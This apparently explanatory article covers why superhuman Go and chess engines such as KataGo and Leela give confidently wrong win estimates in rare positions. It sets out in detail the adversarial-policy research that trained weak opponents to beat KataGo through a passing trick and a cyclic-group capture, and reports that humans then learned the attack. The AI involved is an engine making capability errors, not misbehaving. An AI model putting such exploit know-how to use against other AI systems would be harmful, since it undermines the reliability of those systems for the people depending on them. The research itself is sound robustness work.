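# Confident errors of superhuman Go and chess engines on rare positions

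## What does a game engine's value reading mean?

A game engine is a computer program that plays a board game such as chess or Go. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players of his generation, in 2016. Most strong engines now contain a value network, which is a neural network that takes a position and estimates who will win. A neural network is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The value network's estimate for one position, such as a 99% chance that White wins, is its reading.

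The readings are very accurate in positions that ordinary games produce, but in a few rare kinds of position they are badly wrong with high confidence, at 99% rather than 60%. In Go, the best-known errors involve cyclic groups, which are chains of stones that form a closed loop around enemy stones. A weak program trained only to exploit these errors can beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go engines in the world. In chess, the best-known errors involve fortresses, which are defensive set-ups that the side with more pieces cannot break, so a game that looks won is a draw. Whether a reading is wrong depends on what it estimates, and understanding that requires some knowledge of the two games and of how people build the engines.

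### The rules that matter

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the crossing points of a grid, usually 19 by 19 lines. Stones never move. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it, removing all its stones from the board.

An eye is an empty point that a group encloses. The opponent can play there only if that stone takes the group's last liberty, so a group with two separate eyes is permanently safe because the opponent would have to fill both at once. Players call such a group alive, and a group that cannot avoid capture dead. A false eye looks enclosed, but the stones around it do not all connect, so the opponent can capture a few of them or force the owner to fill the point. In Go Magic's edited interview *David Wu on Building KataGo,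 the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator gives the usual shortcut, which is that an eye is false if the opponent controls at least two of the four corner points around it. Wu adds that this is not a perfect rule.

When two groups enclose each other and neither has two eyes, they are in a capturing race. Each side fills the other's liberties, and the group with fewer liberties usually dies. A ko is a shape in which the players could capture one stone back and forth forever. The rules forbid immediate recapture, so a player must move elsewhere before recapturing, preferably with a threat the opponent must answer.

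The game ends when both players pass. Under Chinese rules, a player's score is the number of their stones on the board plus the empty points they enclose. Japanese and Korean rules count enclosed points and captured stones, and the two methods rarely differ by more than a point. White normally receives a bonus of 6.5 or 7.5 points for moving second, and the half point rules out a draw. A win by half a point counts as much as a win by fifty. In a handicap game, the weaker player takes Black and starts with two or more stones on the board.

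Chess players measure material with rough point values: one for a pawn, three for a knight or bishop, five for a rook and nine for a queen. Material is only a guide, since the aim is checkmate and many games end in a draw. A game is drawn if the player to move has no legal move and is not in check, if neither side has enough pieces left to give mate, or if a player claims a draw when the same position occurs for the third time. Under the fifty-move rule, a player can also claim a draw once each side has made fifty consecutive moves without a capture or pawn move. Fortresses often end that way, because the stronger side moves its pieces back and forth but finds nothing to capture.

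Chess engines' readings can be checked against exact answers in positions with up to seven pieces. Programmers have computed these answers and stored them in tablebases, which give the result with perfect play by both sides and the moves that lead to it (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*). Full-size Go has no equivalent. Wu puts the largest board with a rigorous solution at 5×5, or possibly 5×6, and thinks a proof for 7×7 is beyond present computers. People who doubt a reading on a 19×19 board have to work the position out by hand or play it to the end.

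### How an engine learns to read a position

KataGo and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, both follow the design of AlphaZero, which DeepMind published in 2017. Each engine uses one neural network with two outputs, called heads. The policy head gives each legal move a probability of being worth playing. The value head estimates each player's chance of winning. Before training, the network's weights are random, so both outputs are meaningless.

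The engine uses the network to guide a tree search. It plays out the moves that the policy head favours on an internal board and gets a value reading for each new position it reaches. Each such step is called a visit, and the search averages the readings from its visits. For example, if three visits below move A give 70%, 60% and 50%, and one visit below move B gives 40%, the average is 60% for move A, 40% for move B, and 55% for the position as a whole. A formula directs later visits mostly towards the moves that are doing well, so the overall average moves towards that of the best move. When the search ends, the engine plays the move with the most visits. Analysis software normally shows the search average, not the network's first reading.

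The engine plays better with search than with the network alone, and self-play uses that advantage to produce training data. The engine plays an enormous number of games against itself, searching on every move. For the positions that go into training, the program records how the search divided its visits among the moves and who won the game. Training then adjusts the network's weights so that the policy head more closely matches the search's choices and the value head more closely matches the results. The improved network strengthens the search, which produces better games for the next round of training.

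No human grades the positions. In the plain AlphaZero design the value head has one training target, the result of the game (KataGo adds others, such as the final margin in points). A result is only ever a win or a loss, yet the output is a percentage, and a line of algebra shows why. Take a set of positions that the network cannot tell apart, and let White win a share *p* of the training games that pass through them. Training penalises the squared gap between the reading *v* and the result, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The average penalty is

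*p*(1 − *v*)² + (1 − *p*)*v*²

The penalty's slope is 2(*v* − *p*), so the penalty is smallest when the reading *v* equals *p*, the frequency with which White won.

However, almost no position past the opening occurs twice, so the network's reading of a new position depends on how closely that position resembles ones from the training games. The frequency argument holds well if there were thousands of similar positions, but if there were none, training hasn't constrained the reading and it could be any value. Positions that are absent from the training data or very rare in it are called off-distribution.

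The value head, which predicts the winner, also has less to learn from than the policy head. Each game gives the engine a lot of feedback on whether moves worked and whether groups lived or died but, as Wu points out, only one signal about who won. The value head therefore learns slowly and from noisy data. KataGo compensates by training the policy head on fewer turns of each game and playing more games with the same amount of computation.

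A reading of 80% for White is an estimate that White would win about 80 times in 100 if two copies of the self-play agent took over the game from this point. The self-play agent is the network plus a modest amount of search, with some randomness added so that the games differ. The correct percentage would be different for other players.

A reading is not a statement about perfect play. Neither game involves chance, so with perfect play every position is already won, lost or drawn. Wu's interview has an example of how the two get mixed. KataGo's opening book for the 9×9 board is full of side lines with a win rate of about 70%, and Wu takes this as a sign of how far the board is from being solved. Wu's reasoning is that a solved position would show a definite result, while a 70% reading means the system is unsure. That must be right about perfect play, but if the engine's copies do win seven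 games in ten from such a position, then 70% is the correct reading, and training the value head further against the same opponents would not change it.

### Three numbers in Leela, pawns in Stockfish

In chess, a single percentage can't distinguish a likely draw from equal chances of winning and losing. If a draw counts as half a win, a level ending that is almost certain to be drawn comes out at 50%, and so does a wild position in which a draw is unlikely and each side has the same chance of winning. Leela Chess Zero separates the two cases with an output that its developers call the WDL head, which gives the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. The level ending might get 2%, 96% and 2%, and the wild position 48%, 4% and 48%. For a fortress, the right output assigns nearly all the probability to a draw. Sadmine and colleagues mention another head in Leela that predicts how many moves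 the game has left.

Stockfish, the other leading chess engine, relied for years on an evaluation its programmers wrote by hand, and added a neural network only in version 12. Sadmine and colleagues describe a small network of four layers, built to run fast on an ordinary processor, whereas Leela's much deeper network needs a graphics card. Stockfish makes up for its cruder evaluations by examining far more positions. Its search, known as alpha-beta, assumes that each side picks its best move at every turn, instead of averaging the evaluations, and skips lines that cannot affect the choice.

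Stockfish gives its evaluation in pawns, or in centipawns, which are hundredths of a pawn. A score of +3 used to mean an advantage worth roughly a knight. Since version 15.1, a score of +1.00 has instead meant a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. A score of +6 in a fortress is therefore a forecast of a near-certain win. This forecast has the same condition as Leela's, because the scale is based on games that Stockfish played against itself.

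### Two meanings of "confident"

People who call an engine confident may mean that its probability was extreme, close to 0% or 100%. They may also mean that the probability was trustworthy, so that there was good reason to think 99%, for example, was the right number. Everyday speech doesn't separate these two meanings, but a probability can easily have one property without the other.

Two bent coins can both be estimated to land heads 99% of the time, on very different evidence. Someone has tossed the first coin ten thousand times and got 9,900 heads. No one has tossed the second, and its estimate is a guess by someone who once saw a similar coin. A sensible person would bet heavily on the first coin but would want to see a few tosses of the second before betting on it.

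A plain value head outputs only the 99%, with no second number to indicate how far to trust it. The output has the same form for a common middlegame, backed by many similar training games, as for a shape the network has practically never encountered. Leela's three numbers don't fill this gap, because they divide the probability among three results, and that division may itself be well founded or a wild extrapolation. So when an engine is "confidently wrong" about a cyclic group or a fortress, "confidently" means that its reading was extreme, not that the network gave any information about the reading's reliability.

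### What "superhuman" measures

"Superhuman" has a fairly precise meaning in this field, based on results. Programmers rate engines on the Elo scale, which turns wins and losses into a number. A player rated *d* points above the opponent should score, on average, 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game, or about 0.91 for a gap of 400 points. Matches against champions are another measure. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 and, a year later, Ke Jie 3–0. In Go, a third measure is the handicap that a top professional needs to make the game competitive.

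All of these measures are averages over the positions that the games happened to reach. An engine can score far above every human on them and still make mistakes in particular positions. Tablebases make it possible to count such mistakes in small chess endings. Sadmine and colleagues ran Leela's network without any search on endings with three to five pieces. It chose a move that threw away the win in 1.32% of the won positions, and a move that lost in 1.07% of the drawn ones. In drawn positions with a queen against a rook, the rate was 4.6%. A search of up to 400 positions sharply reduced the mistakes in the four endings where the researchers tried it. The test used an old version of Leela and measured its choice of moves, not its value readings, so the figures are weak evidence about today's engines at full strength. They show that an engine can be superhuman overall while its network still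 makes mistakes in positions whose exact result is known.

### The match in Seoul

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul with a two-stone handicap. KataGo ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards and had 20 seconds per move, according to IT之家's *韩国棋手申真谞再战围棋AI KataGo，受让两子扳平比分* (2026), a Chinese news report. Shin had five hours. The organisers also stopped KataGo from calculating during Shin's turns, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

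观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reported that Shin began the deciding game with an 18.5-point lead and a 99% chance of winning, and won by 11.5 points. Shin had lost the first game from the same handicap and, according to IT之家, the same 99% chance. In that game, KataGo surprised Shin in the opening, and Shin's chance of winning began to fall after move 70. The game had turned in KataGo's favor by move 102, and Shin resigned at move 245.

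Both reports relay the South Korean news agency Yonhap, and neither names the person or program behind the 99% estimate. It was most probably an engine's reading after some search, because KataGo and similar engines display a percentage alongside a lead measured to the half point. A journalist writing without an engine gives an approximate figure, as 羊城晚报 does when it puts the value of two stones at "about 17" points. If the 99% did come from an engine, it is an estimate of how often Black would win from that position if both players were engines of the same strength. It is so high because a lead of 18 points before the first move is crushing between equal players.

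Nobody involved seems to have taken it as a forecast for Shin. The handicap and extra time were meant to give the two sides a roughly equal chance, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), the page for an online course about the match. 观察者网 cites a Yonhap report that most people in the Go world expected Shin to lose and would have counted a single win as a success. It also cites the newspaper *Chosun Ilbo*, which wrote that KataGo had crushed professionals in earlier two-stone handicap games.

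That earlier record is better evidence than the match. If Shin had a 99% chance of winning each of the three games, he would have lost at least one about 3% of the time (1 − 0.99³), which is unlikely but possible. A long run of professionals losing from a 99% start is much harder to explain by luck. The reading may well have been right for a game between two engines, but it did not apply to a human taking two stones against an engine. These losses therefore don't make it an error of the kind that cyclic groups cause.

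The second game, which Shin won by 4.5 points, shows the same gap in more detail. Shin steered the opening into a long standard sequence that filled nearly a quarter of the board by move 53 and left KataGo less room for complications. Shin's lead shrank from 18.5 points to 6, but Shin's winning chance stayed at 99% throughout because a smaller lead is enough when less of the game remains. Then, at move 160, Shin cut off a large white group in the centre. The lead grew to 8 points, but the winning chance fell to 98%, its first drop of the game, because the cut had made the position harder to handle. In the fighting that followed, the winning chance was 89% at its lowest. Shin told reporters afterwards that defeat had seemed certain at one moment in the middle of the game.

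## What did KataGo believe while it was losing to the cyclic attack?

Shin Jin-seo's loss in Seoul from a 99% starting position did not show that the estimate was wrong, because it was an estimate for a game between two engines. In 2022 researchers produced a harder case, in which KataGo put its own chance of winning at 99% and lost to an opponent that a beginner can beat. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes how that opponent was trained and reports KataGo's estimates as it lost. KataGo has no beliefs apart from its outputs, and the two that matter here are its estimated chance of winning and its forecast of the final margin.

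### Training an opponent for one engine

Wang and colleagues kept KataGo's network unchanged and trained a second network, the adversary, only to beat it, whereas in self-play both players improve together. Their program could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights, and the adversary could only place stones or pass. The adversary learned only from its own turns, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not to imitate it.

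The researchers also changed the tree search. AlphaZero-style search normally uses one network to choose both sides' moves, which makes sense in self-play. The adversary's search uses the adversary's own network for its moves, but it draws KataGo's moves from KataGo's policy head. It therefore finds lines that work against the replies KataGo is likely to make, even if a better reply would refute them. The version used for the main results assumes that KataGo plays without search, so it underestimates KataGo when KataGo does search.

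The adversary began with random weights and a much smaller network than KataGo's (6 blocks of layers, compared with 40). A random player loses almost every game to KataGo and learns very little about winning, so the researchers started it against early, weak snapshots of KataGo. They moved it to a stronger snapshot whenever it won more than half of its games. Once it reached the strongest network of the time, they raised KataGo's search in steps, from one visit per move to 131,072, each time the adversary won three-quarters of its games.

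Wang and colleagues estimate that that network plays at the level of a weak professional without search and is superhuman beyond about 128 visits per move. At 512 visits, they place it more than 600 Elo points above the world's top-ranked human. These estimates are rough because they chain together matches between several engines, but the main tests used 4,096 visits, which leaves a wide margin for error.

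The researchers were looking for an adversary that could beat KataGo but would lose to weak human players, even though KataGo beats strong ones. A program that beat KataGo by playing better Go would not have revealed a blind spot.

### The passing attack

The first adversary took 20.4 GPU-days to train (one GPU-day is a day of computation on one graphics card, here an Nvidia V100), or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search.

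As the project's page *Pass attack* describes, the adversary wins by taking one corner, leaving the rest of the board to KataGo and scattering weak stones there. KataGo could easily capture most of them, but it passes instead. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game. Two humans would agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them. The computer rules in these games, a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, remove only stones that an algorithm can prove dead. They also award an empty area to a player only if it borders that player's stones alone, so KataGo doesn't score the empty points around the scattered stones, while the adversary's corner counts in full.

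Wang and colleagues measured KataGo's estimates of its chance of winning in 250 of these games. KataGo passed and lost in 247 and won the other three, a win rate of 1.2%. After its last move, it estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% in every game. It forecast a win by an average of 134.5 points one move before losing by an average of 86. The mean squared error of its score forecasts was 49,742, which corresponds to a typical error of about 223 points on a 361-point board.

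The adversary's own value head predicted the same games accurately, with a mean squared error of 3.18, or a typical error of less than two points. It estimated a 98.6% chance of winning, and the true figure was 98.8%. A small network could therefore evaluate these positions nearly perfectly after training on similar ones. Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo's evaluations failed because the games were so unlike its self-play.

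This is the cleanest measurement in the study because the adversary only had to pass, so almost nothing could happen between KataGo's estimate and the result. By contrast, an engine that gives itself a 99% chance of winning at move 100 and loses at move 300 may have been right at move 100 and blundered later.

KataGo's reading was wrong under the rules it was playing by, which were at least as common in its training as any other set. The researchers had also switched off the optional features that make KataGo pass in a human-friendly way. Some Go players still doubted that this was a real mistake, because a human referee would have given KataGo the game.

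The passing attack works only when KataGo barely looks ahead, so it shows how far off the raw network can be but is weak evidence about KataGo at full strength. The attack stopped working when KataGo used 32 visits per move. Without search, even a crude program that placed random stones near the edge of the board won 45% of its games when KataGo played Black.

### An attack that worked against a superhuman KataGo

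Wang and colleagues then blocked the trick by hand. Their patch prevents KataGo from passing until its only remaining legal moves are inside its own safe territory. The first adversary lost all 1,600 test games against the patched engine. The researchers then trained a new adversary against the patched KataGo, and this one learned the cyclic attack.

The new adversary took about 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of the computation behind KataGo, which Wang and colleagues put at 15,881 GPU-days or more. Much of that went on KataGo's own thinking time in the later training games. Counted in games, the adversary needed about 1 million and KataGo about 57 million. A snapshot of the adversary from roughly halfway through, at 7.6% of KataGo's computation, already won 94% of its games against the patched engine at 4,096 visits. The finished version did better still:

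| KataGo's search per move | Passing patch | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | On | 1,048 | 100% |
| None | Off | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | On | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits | Off | 1,000 | 97.3% |

The patch sometimes forces KataGo to make a harmful move when passing would be best. The adversary did at least as well with the patch off, so its wins did not depend on this flaw. More search by KataGo lowered the adversary's win rate, but the adversary still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits per move.

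The adversary plays badly by ordinary standards. Tony Wang, a novice at Go on the research team, beat it by 36.5 points as Black and by 65.5 as White, according to the project's page *Human games*. The team also let the public play it for a month on KGS, an online Go server, where it ranked around 17 kyu after more than 2,300 games. Kyu grades, used for learners, count down towards 1 as a player improves, so 17 kyu is a novice rank.

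These games were not quite a fair test, because the adversary's search predicted KataGo's replies even though its opponent was human. Wang and colleagues doubt that an accurate model of the human would have helped much, since the attacks often failed even against other snapshots of KataGo. Against KataGo, the adversary did best when its own search used between 128 and 600 visits per move. More visits brought no gain, though they should have helped if it was winning by out-calculating its opponent.

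The adversary's training history supports this too. A Go expert on the team reviewed sample games from successive stages of training and found no consistent method at first. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary regularly beat KataGo playing without search by capturing large groups that were short of liberties, but most of these groups were not loops. From about 270 million steps, it relied mainly on loops. It started to win consistently against KataGo with search only near the end of training, at around 500 million steps. On smaller boards, the finished adversary won only at 12×12 and above, the same sizes at which it built loops.

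The cyclic attack also depends almost entirely on one capture. In ten sample games at 4,096 visits on the project's page *Cyclic attack*, it won eight by 47.5 to 133.5 points and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5 points.

### One game, move by move

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, wrote a commentary on a typical game. KataGo played Black, with the patch on and 1,600 visits per move, against a slightly earlier version of the adversary. The commentary gives KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning only for the opening. For the later stages, the best guide is the pattern Wang and colleagues found across their games, in which that estimate stays above 99% for most of the game and then collapses, often one move before the capture.

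White began with poor, unconventional moves, and by move 9 KataGo's estimated chance of winning as Black was already over 90%. Pelrine agreed that Black had a large advantage, and a human playing Black in a high-level game would have had one too.

At move 20 White started to build the bait, a small square-shaped group in one quarter of the board that any experienced player would count as dead. Elsewhere White played mostly on the second and third lines from the edge and let Black take the centre. The researchers suspect that this helped later, because KataGo was so strong in the centre that it did not need to answer many of White's moves there.

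At move 74 White began to use the "dead" stones. Over more than a hundred moves, White surrounded the black group in the top left as it curled round and joined up with itself, forming a cyclic group. At this stage KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is typically above 99%. Black was still winning, since simple moves would have rescued the group and kept a huge lead. Pelrine thought that even someone with a few months' experience might have found them.

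Move 189 was Black's last chance to save the group, by playing at one particular point. Black played elsewhere, and the game went on for another 109 moves with no prospect of recovery. According to the project's page *Game analysis*, White won by 83.5 points.

### When was the reading wrong?

Before move 189, a 99% win estimate for Black was correct about the position, because Black would have won with good play from both sides. It was still badly wrong as a forecast of this game, because KataGo was not going to find the good play. After move 189, the same estimate would have been wrong about the position as well.

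KataGo's position can be lost for only a few moves before the capture. Pelrine and his colleagues examined 25 games that the adversary had won against a KataGo using relatively little search, and found the last move in each at which KataGo could still have won. KataGo's group was captured about six moves later on average. Some of KataGo's 99% readings in the middle of the game were therefore accurate, because it was still winning and only later made the losing mistake.

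A third standard for the 99% reading is its own definition, how often Black would win if two copies of KataGo played on from that position. The copy playing White might also evaluate the loop as safe and never attack it. In that case, 99% could be a fair forecast of self-play even if White has a forced win.

Against this opponent, though, KataGo's readings were very poor forecasts. If its 99% readings had been calibrated for these games, it would have lost about 10 in 1,000 from such positions. It lost 973 of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits.

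Wang and colleagues tracked the error as the games progressed using cross-entropy loss, a standard penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual result. With natural logarithms, a 50% forecast has a loss of 0.69 whoever wins. A 99% forecast has a loss of only 0.01 if it is right but 4.6 if it is wrong, and a wrong 99.9% forecast has a loss of 6.9.

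They averaged this penalty over games at 4,096 visits and compared it with the penalty in self-play. In the games that the adversary won, KataGo's penalty was above the self-play level for most of the game and fell close to it only about 40 to 50 moves before the end. This is consistent with KataGo's confidence collapsing just before the capture, because play often continued long afterwards. Averaging only over KataGo's defeats makes its forecasts look worse because it leaves out the games in which they came true, but there were too few of those games to change the result much.

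The collapse was not always a single drop. *Game analysis* follows a different game, which the researchers picked at random, through a ko fight that decided the fate of the loop. KataGo had White, again with 4,096 visits per move, and these were its readings:

| Move | KataGo's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | under 1% |
| 254 | over 99% |
| 266 | under 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | under 1% |

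The adversary captured the group at move 273, and KataGo's estimated probability of winning stayed below 1% until the game ended 74 moves later. The adversary's estimates changed much more slowly over the same stretch and were less extreme.

A forecast naturally moves during a ko fight, because a single threat can decide whether a capture works, but a good forecast already allows for that. If 99% is the right probability, the forecast can later fall to 1% in at most one case out of 99, since otherwise the later forecasts would average less than 99%. The same limit applies to a rise from 1% to 99%. KataGo's forecast went from one extreme to the other four times between moves 250 and 272. The chance of that happening to a correct forecaster is at most (1/99)⁴, or about one in 96 million, so neither extreme deserved much trust during the fight.

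KataGo's occasional wins are not good evidence that it saw the danger. Pelrine's team looked at ten games the adversary lost. In all ten, the adversary had built a loop or come within one stone of it. In four, the adversary missed a chance to capture KataGo's group. In the other six, KataGo broke out by capturing some of the surrounding stones or connecting to another group, but these were mostly moves that a player with a large lead might make anyway to finish the game.

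### People can use the attack too

Pelrine learned the method from the adversary's game records and then played it without computer help. The human attacker places a group for the engine to surround, surrounds the engine's stones in turn, and makes their capture certain before the engine defends. Meanwhile, the attacker has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

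On KGS, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a customised KataGo that was the strongest bot available on the server at the time. In the remaining game the attack captured the loop, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. Pelrine also gave the bot handicaps of three, five and nine stones and won each time. Wang and colleagues reckon that a human professional given nine stones would beat any opponent, human or machine, virtually every time.

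In the nine-stone game, Pelrine had surrounded the bot's group by move 141, but the ring had many gaps. The bot could easily have made the group safe or captured important stones in the ring. It did neither, and by move 227 it had lost the group and resigned.

No one published the bot's estimated chance of winning during these games, but when it resigned gives an idea of it, since engines normally resign only when that estimate is very low. In one of the even games, by move 189 the bot could no longer save its loop of stones, but it played on for nearly 40 more moves and resigned only after the group was captured.

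KataGo's choice of moves also suggests that it misread the position. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online essay that teaches the attack to human players, notes that the engine tends to play elsewhere when it should be defending its group. The moves it picks instead are often small and slightly slack, like the ones AlphaGo made when it was far ahead. These engines mainly try to maximise their chance of winning, so if the estimate is above 99% after every sensible move, a move that rescues the group rates hardly better than one that gains a point in a corner.

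The human games also show that Pelrine had learned a general plan, which worked with different openings, in different parts of the board, and against more than one network. From the computer results alone, the trained adversary could have found only a freakish sequence of moves that happens to upset one particular network. A person cannot memorise such a sequence for every game.

### Other engines

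Wang and colleagues also tested their adversary on two Go engines it had not trained against. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero (not the chess engine Leela Chess Zero), which played with up to 40,000 visits per move. It won 5 of 142 games (3.5%) against Facebook's ELF OpenGo, which played with 80,000 visits per move, enough for an earlier, weaker version to win all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals.

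These rates are low, but a novice-level player should never beat either engine, and even the best humans hardly ever do. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's moves, so it constantly mispredicted its actual opponent's. The project's page *Transfer* lists two of its wins against Leela Zero, by 354.5 and 367.5 points. With White's 6.5-point bonus, these are the largest margins possible for Black and White respectively, so the adversary must have owned all 361 points at the end of both games.

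Humans, who can adapt the plan to their opponent, did much better. Pelrine won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits per move, and also beat both Leela Zero and KataGo at 100,000. Other players have since used cyclic attacks to defeat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and Tencent's FineArt. Other engines therefore share KataGo's weakness, although the win rates are too patchy to show whether every engine has it to the same degree.

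At about the same time, Timbers, Bard and colleagues at DeepMind and the University of Alberta developed a similar kind of attack, described in *Approximate Exploitability* (2022). They trained opponents against two Go agents built on the AlphaZero design. One agent's value head had learned from the final results of games, and the other's from the agent's own estimates 25 steps later. The second agent was stronger and won about 77% of their games against each other, but it was easier to exploit. The trained opponent beat it in about 40% of games, and beat the weaker agent in only about 20%.

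When Timbers and colleagues gradually increased the agent's search during training, from 1 simulation per move to 800, the opponent's win rate rose to around 90%. Wang and colleagues, citing the same experiment, give win rates of 90% against an agent without search and 65% against one with 800 simulations. They estimate that the agent at 800 simulations was between a top-300 human and slightly superhuman in strength, so it was a weaker target than KataGo at 4,096 visits. The experiment is good evidence that other AlphaZero-style players have weaknesses that a specialised opponent can find, but Timbers and colleagues report win rates and not value readings, so it doesn't show whether those players were as sure of winning as KataGo was.

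## Why does the network misjudge a group that forms a loop?

The cyclic attack beats KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and FineArt, which were built by different teams, so their failures probably share a cause. David Wu, KataGo's creator, offers the leading explanation. He thinks the networks never learned to judge groups properly and rely on a shortcut that works for almost all groups but fails on those that loop back to themselves.

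### Counting in circles

Wu, who posts on Go forums as lightvector, described the shortcut in *Ars Technica article about go*, a discussion thread about the attack. In his description, the network starts anywhere on the group and counts liberties and eyes in every direction until the group ends. It treats the group as safe if it counts two eyes, or if it counts more liberties than the neighbouring groups have. Wu admits that this oversimplifies what a network does.

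The shortcut works on ordinary groups because their stones connect like a tree, with branches that end. A count that moves from stone to stone without turning back follows every branch to its end and includes each stone once. In a loop, the count never reaches an end, so it keeps going around and adds the same liberties again on every lap.

Most Go engines use convolutional networks, in which each layer calculates the numbers for a point from the previous layer's numbers at that point and the points around it. Information therefore spreads a short distance across the board with each layer. A network could imitate the walk by passing running totals from each stone's position to its neighbours, one step per layer.

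Number the stones along a group and let *l*(*i*) be the number of liberties next to stone *i*. After *k* layers, the running total at stone *i* is

*l*(*i* − *k*) + … + *l*(*i*) + … + *l*(*i* + *k*)

On a straight chain, the terms beyond the two ends are zero, so the total stops growing once it reaches the true count. On a ring of *n* stones, stone *i* + *n* is stone *i* again, so the total keeps growing with every layer. It passes the true count at about *n*/2 layers and reaches double that count at *n* layers.

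Suppose a black ring of 20 stones has five liberties, each next to a different stone, and the white group surrounding it has eight. Neither group has an eye, they share no liberties, and the white stones inside the ring have too many liberties for Black to capture them first. White needs five moves to capture the ring and Black needs eight to capture the surrounding group, so Black loses the race even if it moves first.

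The running totals give a different picture:

| Layers | Ring's total (true count 5) | Besiegers' liberties | Apparent winner of the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 or 6 | 8 | White |
| 20 | 10 or 11 | 8 | Black |
| 30 | 15 or 16 | 8 | Black |

White's group doesn't form a loop in this example, so its liberty count is correct. But the liberties of Black's ring are counted twice, so Black seems to win the race even if White moves first, and a defensive move seems unnecessary.

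The error also shrinks as the ring loses liberties, because doubling a count of 5 adds five liberties that don't exist, while doubling a count of 1 adds only one. This fits the games KataGo lost, where its estimated chance of winning stayed high until shortly before the capture.

To count a loop correctly, the network would have to track which stones it had already included, which is harder to learn. Wu estimates that the shortcut works on more than 99.9% of the data from natural games, so the errors add very little to the network's training loss. Some large loops are safe for other reasons, so the network judges them correctly despite the wrong count. Small loops, such as the stones around a one-point eye, cause no trouble.

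A couple of years before anyone built an adversary, Wu tested ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero on cyclic groups and found that both often misjudged them. Wu distinguishes this problem from long capturing races and ko fights, which are also hard for engines but don't explain these errors.

The adversary's early wins against KataGo without search suggest that the network's errors weren't limited to loops, because most of the large groups the adversary captured in those games were not loops. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo often made the capture unavoidable by filling one of its last two liberties to keep two groups connected. The network therefore also misjudged the liberties of some ordinary groups. That earlier attack almost never worked once KataGo searched 4,096 visits per move, but the attack on loops still did.

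### When false eyes are real

The corner rule, the usual shortcut for telling false eyes from real ones, is also unreliable for groups that form loops. The standard exception is a shape players call the two-headed dragon.

Two curved arms of black stones can form a ring, with one empty point between them at each of the two places where they meet. White holds two of the corners around each empty point, so by the corner rule both eyes are false and the group looks dead.

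An ordinary false eye fails once it is the last liberty of some surrounding stones. But in the two-headed dragon, each arm touches both empty points. A white stone on either point would have no liberties and capture nothing, because both arms would still have the other point as a liberty. White can't usefully play on either point, so both eyes are real and the group lives.

In the podcast interview that Go Magic edited, Wu says that people also misjudge this shape at first but usually understand it soon after someone explains it. A network depends more on its training data, where such shapes are very rare, and it wrongly extrapolates from ordinary groups.

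A network that relied on the corner rule would read a living two-headed dragon as dead, which is the opposite of the error in the cyclic attack. A network that kept counting around the loop would count the two eyes several times and correctly read the group as alive, but for the wrong reason. Overcounting therefore can't explain every mistake about loops. In the more recent interview, Wu says that several rules of thumb for ordinary groups fail on loops, and that people are not entirely sure why networks make these mistakes.

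### Closing the loop with one stone

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside KataGo's network. They prepared pairs of boards that differ by only a stone or two, with a closed loop on one board and a broken or unfinished loop on the other. The game is otherwise practically the same on both boards, with the same groups alive, the same best moves and the same player ahead. In a pair they built by hand, every group also has the same number of liberties on both boards.

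A network that counted correctly would evaluate both boards almost the same, but many versions of KataGo, running without search, evaluated them very differently. The same happened with a pair from a real game between a member of the team and KataGo. This is the best evidence that the loop itself matters, because other possible causes, such as a very large group or a crowded board, are present on both boards.

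The researchers then compared the network's activations, which are the numbers it calculates on the way to its outputs. Each main layer of this network has 256 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for every point on the board. At layer 26, two or three channels changed across the entire board when the researchers closed or broke the loop. Two of these channels stood out in every pair that involved a real change to the loop:

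| Pair of boards | Difference between them | Status of the group | Response of the two channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built by hand | Two adjacent stones swap colours | Dead | Strong |
| From a game against a human | One stone changes colour | Dead | Strong |
| Adapted from a game against the adversary | One stone moves by one point | Alive | Visible but fainter |
| Control, from the same game against the adversary | One stone moves, but the loop is already broken on both boards | No closed loop | None |

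The control pair shows that moving a stone is not enough to set these channels off.

Wang and colleagues also compared nine versions of KataGo on the same board. The last two had trained on some positions with loops. At layer 26, the newest version differed from the one they had attacked in the same channels that changed when the loop on the board was broken. Training on loops had therefore changed the network's activations in much the same way.

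These results show where in the network the loop has an effect, but they don't show that the network counts liberties twice. The nine versions differed little up to about layer 11, but clearly from about layer 16, and especially around layers 21 and 22. Because these differences appear before layer 26, Wang and colleagues warn that the channels at layer 26 may not be the root cause, even though the loop affects them most.

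Those channels may just reflect the network's estimate of who is winning. A liberty count would presumably appear at the stones of the ring, but these channels change over the whole board. Their sign also depends on whose turn it is, as it would if they tracked whether the player to move is ahead. The response is weaker when the group is alive, which also fits, since the group's owner is then winning whether or not the loop is closed. If the channels do reflect this estimate, they would respond to any mistake that changed it.

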